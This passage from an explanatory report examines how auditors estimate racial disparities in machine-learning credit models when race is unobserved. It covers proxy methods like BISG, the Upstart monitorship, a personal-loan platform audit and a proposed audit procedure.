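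Small errors in those averages can still cause large errors in estimated approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants and 5% of its applicants are Black. If the average probability of being Black is half a percentage point too high among approved applicants, the estimated Black approval rate will be 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.05, or 9 points, too high.

The method also cannot recover racial differences in default rates. Suppose 100 borrowers have identical inputs, half of them are Black, and ten default. Weighting assigns five defaults to each group, although the true numbers could be two and eight. Borrowers with the same inputs can differ in ways the lender doesn't observe, such as whether relatives could help with a missed payment. The auditor therefore cannot use these probabilities to learn whether the model predicts default less accurately for one group, or whether it rejects more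 Black applicants who would have repaid.

This limits the method's use in court. According to Kumar and colleagues, higher courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants rather than of all applicants. Weighting still works if "qualified" means having a credit score above 700 and the score is one of the inputs, but not if it means that the applicant would have repaid.

### Adding the decision to the proxy

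*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different remedy, which does not require every input. Its method, like BIRDiE, uses the lender's decision as evidence of race, but it estimates the relationship between the two from a sample of people whose race is known.

Bayes' theorem gives a group's approval rate if the probabilities are right for approved and rejected applicants. In the four-row example, 40% of the 1,500 approved applicants are Black, as are 80% of the 500 rejected applicants. That makes 600 approved and 400 rejected Black applicants, for an approval rate of 60%. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues prove that this calculation is correct in a large sample if the average probability matches the group's true share among approved applicants and among rejected applicants. They call this condition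 mean consistency.

Their first method, contextual BISG, combines census counts with a labelled sample. Suppose the census lists 1,000 adults in a tract, 100 of them Black. The auditor might give the census a weight of 0.1, so it counts as 100 people, 10 of them Black. If the labelled sample contains 50 rejected applicants from the tract, 20 of them Black, the combined Black share for rejected applicants is 30/150, or 20%. The auditor then uses surnames as in ordinary BISG. If the sample has nobody from a tract, the estimate relies on the census alone.

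Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested this method on about 200,000 North Carolina voters, using party membership in place of a lending decision. They trained it on half the voters, and it estimated each party's racial makeup in the other half nearly perfectly. BISG and two of its successors made larger errors, especially for minority groups.

Their second method trains a classifier on BISG's probabilities, the lending decision and other facts about the applicant. They tested it on 1,459,501 mortgage records from five eastern states. The public file has no surnames, so BISG used only the census tract. The classifier also used income, loan amount, the decision and any reason for rejection. It estimated approval rates more accurately than BISG for all four racial groups in the test, with especially large improvements for Black and Hispanic applicants.

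The classifier had more information than BISG, used a different estimator, and was trained on applicants from the same market, so the comparison does not show which of these changes helped most. It was much more mean-consistent than BISG for Hispanic and Asian applicants, but no more so for Black and white applicants.

The amount of labelled data is a bigger problem for a car lender or card issuer. The classifier trained on 70% of the records, or about a million applicants with reported race. An auditor who knew the race of a random sample of 10,000 applicants, a tenth of them Black, could measure the approval gap directly to within about three percentage points, without a classifier. A classifier would be more useful if it could learn from a lender's mortgage applicants and estimate race for its car-loan applicants, but the study did not test that.

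### Training a classifier on BISG's guesses

If an auditor has no reported race and uses BISG's probabilities as the training labels, the classifier will learn to predict BISG's output, rather than race itself, from the model's inputs.

Let b be an applicant's BISG probability of being Black. With enough data, the classifier learns q(X), the average of b among applicants with inputs X. If the lender's decision depends only on X, then:

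E[q(X) f(X)] = E[b × f(X)]

The right-hand side is the gap an auditor would estimate by weighting with BISG directly, so using the classifier does not change the estimate.

Suppose that, in the four-row example, BISG gives Black applicants an average probability of 75% and white applicants an average of 25%, whatever their income and bank balance. The first row is 20% Black, so its average BISG probability is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 25%, or 35%. The averages in the other rows are 45%, 55% and 65%. With a classifier that learned these averages perfectly, the estimated gap would be 15 points, half its true size. Testing the classifier against more BISG labels would not reveal this error.

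In this example, an auditor who knew the averages of 75% and 25% could work backwards to the true shares. Real errors are less uniform. In Baines and Courchane's mortgage data, for example, BISG's Black label was wrong more often at higher credit scores. A classifier that uses credit scores would learn this error pattern as if it were a real difference between races, and no single correction would remove it.

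### Testing individual inputs

The simplest test of an input compares how closely it is related to race with how much it helps the model predict default. FinRegLab describes this as the most common approach among lenders, but some people it consulted consider it too crude. An input that is weakly related to both race and default is not obviously a proxy for race just because its relationship to race is slightly stronger.

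A better test is whether the input still predicts default among people of the same race. Suppose a lender records whether applicants shop at a certain chain of stores. It has 1,000 Black borrowers, of whom 10% default, and 1,000 white borrowers, of whom 5% default. The chain's customers include 600 of the Black borrowers and 200 of the white borrowers, and within each race, customers and non-customers default at the same rate. In the combined data, 8.8% of the chain's customers default, compared with 6.7% of other borrowers. A model without data on race would therefore treat shopping there as a sign of risk, although it predicts default only because it is correlated with race.

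The Federal Reserve used this idea in its 2007 study of credit scores. It reasoned that a characteristic that predicts default only because it reveals race would no longer predict default in a model that controlled for race or covered one racial group. According to FinRegLab, some lenders now run similar checks on machine-learning models by training separate models for different groups or measuring how much an input improves predictions within each group.

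Machine learning makes these tests less reliable because an input may reveal race only when combined with others. Suppose two yes-or-no inputs always match for Black applicants and always differ for white applicants. A "yes" on each input could be equally common in both groups, so testing either input alone would find nothing, but the pair would identify every applicant's race. A flexible model can find such patterns. Kumar and colleagues add that researchers don't agree on how to measure a single input's importance in a complex model. One approach measures how much the output changes when the input changes. Another measures how much more accurate the model is with the input than without it, and the two approaches can rank inputs differently.

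Using BISG in these tests can also make an input based on the address, such as local house prices, seem more closely related to race than it is, because BISG estimates race partly from the address. Using reported race would avoid this.

### When a race-correlated input is discriminatory

Most useful credit data are correlated with race to some degree, so correlation alone cannot be the test of discrimination. Income, the clearest case, differs on average between racial groups, but it also helps show whether a person of any race can afford the payments. FinRegLab notes that federal regulators have never set a level of correlation at which an input becomes an impermissible stand-in for race. A correlation could be evidence of the intent that the CFPB's 2026 rule requires, but it would not prove that intent.

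Critics would set a stricter standard. Kumar and colleagues cite Bartlett and co-authors, who consider it illegitimate to use a variable that remains significantly correlated with race after accounting for the fundamentals of credit risk. They also cite Prince and Schwarcz, who say "proxy discrimination" occurs whenever a variable predicts an outcome because of its correlation with a protected trait. Prince and Schwarcz classify this as a form of disparate impact, so it does not depend on intent. By either standard, using the store chain in the example would be unacceptable even if an algorithm chose it and nobody at the lender noticed.

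One objection applies even to inputs that pass the within-group test. FinRegLab reports concerns that credit data reflect decades of discrimination in many parts of the economy. A low bank balance may predict default accurately and still result partly from unequal pay or from parents who could not get a mortgage. Defenders of using such data reply that ignoring real differences in risk would lead to loans that people cannot repay, which harms borrowers too. Statistical tests cannot settle this dispute, because both sides can accept the same correlations and still disagree about how lenders should be allowed to use them.

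Gillis concludes that regulators should judge a model by its outcomes instead of trying to remove individual stand-ins for race. This avoids the problem of inputs that reveal race only in combination, and it allows direct comparison of models. But the audit then depends entirely on the measured gap in outcomes, so a lender without data on reported race would need a labelled sample or a well-supported estimate before anyone could apply the standard.

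## Audits of machine-learning lenders in practice

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, December 2025) audits a large American online platform for unsecured personal loans. The four researchers had access to every input to the platform's underwriting model, which outsiders rarely get, but the platform withheld the model's risk scores. Software makes all of the platform's approval and pricing decisions, so loan officers' discretion does not complicate the results.

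### A platform audit that measured profit

The main sample was 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019, with each borrower's monthly repayments. A second file covered 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. The platform supplied BISG probabilities for race and used first names to estimate sex. It could not infer a race for 14.6% of the borrowers or a sex for 17%.

Coots and colleagues defined discriminatory pricing as a price difference between groups that creditworthiness does not explain. To test for it, they compared the lender's internal rate of return on loans to each group. This is the annual discount rate at which the present value of the repayments equals the amount lent. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to every group should earn about the same return. If one group's loans earn more, the lender is charging that group too much for its risk.

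| Group | Average annual percentage rate | Default rate | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers paid interest rates 0.8 percentage points higher than white borrowers. Coots and colleagues concluded that the pricing still favoured Black borrowers, because the extra interest did not cover the losses from their additional defaults. An audit that compared only interest rates would miss this. The pricing also favoured men over women.

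The researchers found evidence against two innocent explanations for the gaps in returns. The first was that groups with lower returns were safer, since the platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans. But the platform's target returns for Black and male borrowers were among the highest. The second was that Black borrowers and men were better at turning down expensive offers. But the gaps remained when the researchers used the application file to estimate returns as if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested.

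The risk model was the more likely cause. Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the platform's inputs, without race or sex. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. The platform's prices fit the same pattern, since Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers who paid the same interest rate.

Adding race and sex to the rebuilt model corrected these errors but barely improved its ranking of borrowers, raising the AUC from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that checked only the AUC would have missed the problem. With the corrected model, approval rates would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by about 1 point for other racial groups. Lenders cannot legally use such a model, and it would also widen the approval gap that a search for a less discriminatory alternative tries to narrow.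 Whether this platform treats Black borrowers too harshly or too leniently therefore depends on the definition of discrimination, even before accounting for proxy error.

### How proxy error affects the profit gap

Coots and colleagues used the BISG probabilities as weights. They then repeated the analysis with each person assigned to their most likely group and got similar results. This is a useful check on the choice of estimator, but any errors in the probabilities would affect both versions.

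Access to every model input can remove this problem for a model's approvals, but not for a lender's returns, because returns also depend on whether borrowers repay.

If Black borrowers earn the lender less than other borrowers with the same surname and address, weighting loans by the probability of each borrower's race understates the difference in returns. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that the true disparities may be larger than their estimates. In the extreme case where returns depend on race but not on name or neighbourhood, the correlation of 0.70 from the CFPB's mortgage test would make the true gap about twice the measured one. The evidence that loans to Black borrowers earned less is therefore stronger than the estimate of how much less, provided the probabilities are reasonably well calibrated for this platform's borrowers.

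The audit provides little information about approvals, because a lender could reject Black applicants at random, price loans accurately for those it approved, and still pass the profit test.

### The Upstart monitorship

Approvals were the main concern at Upstart, an online platform whose machine-learning model uses applicants' education as well as their credit records. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center argued that education data could disadvantage communities of colour. Upstart and the two groups appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm worked with the data-science company Sentrana and BLDS, the testing company that later joined NFHA's lawsuit over the 2026 rule.

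Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. Nobody measured how much these changes affected the results.

According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), Upstart supplied BISG probabilities, and the monitor used them as weights, without a cut-off. To infer sex, it used first names with an 80% cut-off. It did not test outcomes for American Indian or multiracial applicants because BISG is too unreliable for these groups.

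The monitor treated a gap as large enough to investigate if the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the usual 0.80. For interest rates, it divided the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation across all applicants and set the threshold at 0.30. Gaps also had to be statistically significant.

In the first quarter of 2021, the approval ratio was below 0.90 only for Black applicants. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above 0.90. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were all within the 0.30 limit. Approval and pricing gaps are linked at Upstart because it rejects applicants whose calculated interest rate is above the lender's maximum. Banks with lower maximums therefore tend to have larger approval gaps and smaller pricing gaps.

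The ratio for Black applicants was still below 0.90 in early 2022. Hispanic applicants now did worse than white applicants, after doing slightly better a year earlier, but their ratio remained above 0.90. Relman Colfax did not publish the exact ratios. Upstart called the gap for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

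Weighting tends to understate approval gaps. This strengthens the finding for Black applicants, because a weighted ratio below 0.90 probably reflects an even lower true ratio. It also weakens the reassurance about Hispanic applicants, because the true ratio can be below 0.90 even when the weighted ratio is above it. For example, suppose weighting gives approval rates of 55.2% for Hispanic applicants and 60% for everyone else, a ratio of 0.92. If approval depended on ethnicity but not on name or address, the CFPB's correlation of 0.81 for Hispanic applicants would imply a true ratio of about 0.88.

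The monitor also tested whether individual inputs served as proxies for race. It found none that strongly predicted race on its own, but its method could not detect inputs that predict race only in combination.

### The search for another model

Because of the gap for Black applicants, the monitor searched for a less discriminatory alternative. It trained models with many combinations of Upstart's inputs and different training settings, then compared each model's approval ratios and prediction errors with those of the original. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two of these models, Model 2 and Model 4.

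| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Higher for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would have raised its direct revenue, but its lenders and investors would have borne the expected loss. The profit estimates assume that the original model's predictions are exactly right, which favours the original. Model 2 predicted default as well as the original did. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished.

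### How much accuracy a fairer model may lose

Upstart and the monitor, Relman Colfax, could not agree on how accurate an alternative model had to be. Because a model's measured error varies with the loans used to test it, Relman Colfax estimated that the original model's average error would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time. In its view, an alternative with an average error in that range would meet Upstart's business needs. Model 2's average error was within the range, but Model 4's was not.

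Upstart compares two models on the same sets of loans to test whether one is reliably more accurate. This is the more sensitive test, because a set of loans that is hard for one model to predict is usually hard for the other too. Relman Colfax, the monitor, replied that a difference can be statistically reliable and still too small to matter. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. The monitor treated that result with caution because it had used later data to help choose the alternative's inputs.

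Upstart's standard could rule out a fairer model over a trivial loss of accuracy. The monitor's range depends on the amount of testing, and Relman Colfax calculated that it would shrink from 10 points to about 5 with the larger number of tests Upstart normally runs. With enough data, almost no alternative would qualify, even though the cost of switching had not changed. A limit based on lost profit would address the business question more directly, but it would need better estimates than those in the table.

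The dispute was unresolved when the monitorship ended. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger for a search. But, citing operating costs, it planned to use its newest search method to reduce approval gaps only when the ratio fell below 0.80. Relman Colfax warned that a lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model. Upstart said its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

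### Federal examiners and a state settlement

CFPB examiners ran similar searches. In January 2025, the agency reported in a special edition of *Supervisory Highlights* on advanced technology that credit card lenders' scoring models produced worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. Some of the models had more than a thousand inputs. Using open-source debiasing software, examiners built alternative models that appeared to reduce the disparities with comparable accuracy. The examiners told lenders to test their models and document how they weighed disparities against business needs. The agency did not name the lenders, so outsiders cannot check how much of the improvement depended on how examiners measured race.

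That approach soon lost federal support. Even before the April 2025 executive order on disparate impact, the CFPB had said it would not pursue bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence".

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. It also alleged that an input based on the average loan default rate at an applicant's college penalised Black and Hispanic applicants, and that a rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The settlement required Earnest to test its models and improve its oversight of them.

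A state can establish the failure to test and the immigration rule from a lender's own records, without estimating anyone's race. The size of the harm from the college default rate is harder to establish because it depends on a measured gap between racial groups.

### How lenders test their own models

Few lenders publish their tests, so the best evidence on ordinary practice comes from interviews. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. The sample did not include smaller lenders or state regulators.

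Many participants described BISG as the industry standard, largely because the CFPB had published it. One vendor said "it's not perfect" but "we can all coalesce around" it. But Black and colleagues argue that lenders with an approved way to infer race have a reason not to collect reported race, which they would need to check the inference.

Lenders agree much less on what to do with the estimates. They commonly calculate adverse impact ratios, but they differ on how large a gap must be before they act. One institution compares a model's predicted default rates for each group with the group's past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it does not widen the existing gap between groups. Another often skips statistical tests for models that use ordinary credit data, because it expects to be able to justify those models.

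Most participants said their firms search for fairer alternatives by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. This is a weak method for machine learning, because the remaining inputs can often replace the one removed. A few firms build thousands of candidates and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. Others accept no loss of performance. One vendor described modellers who argued that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Executives can also reject a fairer model if they are willing to accept the legal risk.

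Regulators' examinations motivated this work more than lawsuits did. One lawyer said that the wish to avoid an unpleasant examination was a stronger reason to search for alternatives than fear of litigation. But examinations also encouraged paperwork that justified existing models. Federal examiners are withdrawing from disparate impact, and some states are trying to fill the gap but are "stretched thin", according to *(Un)supervised*, an Elicitation newsletter article by one of the study's authors.

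Current industry guidance offers lenders little help with these choices. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), written with a working group of banks, covers model design, validation and explanations for rejected applicants. It does not cover fair lending in detail because federal regulators were changing the rules. According to the framework, other rules and human reviews can limit or override a model's effect. An audit that tests only the model may therefore not reveal what happens to applicants.

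### When a model search selects proxy error

A lender that compares many models and picks the one with the smallest measured gap tends to pick one whose gap the proxy understates, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

If the BISG probabilities are well calibrated, the true gap in approval rates is the weighted gap plus a hidden gap. The hidden gap comes from differences in approval between Black and white people with the same surname and address. Weighting cannot detect it, so a search based on weighting does nothing to keep it small.

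Consider four invented models that predict default equally well:

| Model | Weighted gap | Hidden gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 points | 5 points | 12 points |
| First alternative | 5 points | 3 points | 8 points |
| Second alternative | 4 points | 7 points | 11 points |
| Third alternative | 2 points | 11 points | 13 points |

The lender would choose the third alternative and report that it had cut the gap from 7 points to 2, when the actual gap had grown from 12 points to 13. This could happen if the third alternative approved more people in mostly Black neighbourhoods but relied more heavily on bank balances, which favour white applicants within each neighbourhood.

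The error can change the ranking only if it differs between models. If the hidden gap were 5 points for all four models, the lender would still choose the right one but would understate the remaining gap.

More candidates make the problem worse. Suppose that 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and that proxy error shifts each measured gap independently, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The smallest measured gap will be about 7.5 points on average, and none of the apparent improvement will be real. With 1,000 models, it will be about 6.8 points. In a real search the true gaps also differ, so part of the improvement is usually real. If true gaps and proxy errors vary equally and independently, about half of the improvement is real. Candidate models also resemble one another, which reduces the effect.

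The usual protections against overfitting do not solve this problem. The Upstart monitor repeatedly resampled the applicants to check whether chance in the sample could explain improvements in approval ratios. But the hidden gap is a property of the model and the population, so it will reappear in a new sample if the auditor measures race in the same way. Model 2's improvement may still be real, but the test could not rule out that proxy error contributed to it.

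Black and colleagues describe a bank that lets its modellers check a draft model for bias but limits the number of checks to stop them from working out applicants' race indirectly. The limit should also reduce selection error but lead modellers to find fewer good alternatives.

A better protection is to compare the original and chosen models on applicants whose race is known and whom the lender left out of the search. This needs less data than measuring either model's gap precisely, because only applicants whom the two models treat differently affect the comparison. With 10,000 applicants, a tenth of them Black, and models that disagree on 6% of applicants in each group, the margin of error is about 1.6 points for the change in the gap, compared with about 3 points for a single model's gap.

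### An audit procedure

The following steps are for auditing approvals. An auditor of prices can follow the same order but first needs to define a fair price, because the platform audit reached a different conclusion from the one interest rates alone would support.

1. Request the data. Ask for every application, including rejected and withdrawn ones, with the name, address, date, model version, all model inputs and score. Get the model's decision separately from the final decision, so that any changes by staff are visible. Also ask which rules removed applicants before the model scored them. At Upstart, partner banks' minimum requirements did this. Run BISG again instead of relying on the lender's probabilities, and record which census files it used.

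2. Report the match rates. State how many applicants had a listed surname and how many addresses led to a block group, a tract or only a ZIP code. Compare approval rates for matched and unmatched applicants. In the platform audit, borrowers of unknown race had a default rate of 10.9%, close to the overall 11.3%. That is mildly reassuring, but it does not reveal their racial mix.

3. Obtain a sample with known race. The lender can survey a random sample of approved and rejected applicants as part of a self-test. Report how many answered and how they differ from those who did not. If the lender also makes mortgages, those applicants are a weaker substitute, because they may differ from people seeking other loans. Divide the sample at random before using it. One half is for checking the proxy, and the other stays out of any model search until the lender has chosen a model.

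4. Check calibration. Group the first half of the sample by BISG probability and compare the average probability in each group with the reported share. Repeat the check separately for approved and rejected applicants, because different errors in those two groups directly distort the approval gap. If the probabilities are off, adjust them and report results with and without the adjustment. If the sample is large enough, also calculate the gap directly from reported race.

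5. Use at least two estimators with opposite assumptions. Weighting and regression are such a pair. Check whether the regression gives impossible approval rates. If the known-race sample can support a classifier built on all the model's inputs, use it as a third estimate for the model's own decisions.

6. Report a range. Include the results from each estimator and from any plausible racial mixes, then add the sampling error at both ends. Weighting and regression give a minimum and a maximum only if the assumptions about direction from the earlier section are reasonable for this lender. If they are not, report the wider limits that follow from counting alone. Give the adverse impact ratio as a range too, and say if it includes 0.80 or 0.90. For a new model, report the change in the gap on the half of the sample that the search did not use.

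7. Match the wording to the result. "Under these assumptions, the lender approved Black applicants 7 to 20 percentage points less often than white applicants" is a claim that such an audit can support. "The lender discriminated" is not, because the gap does not account for credit risk or establish intent. A result within a threshold also needs careful wording. The parties' joint announcement, Protect Borrowers' *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024), stated that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities". The monitor had found them for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but none exceeded its threshold.
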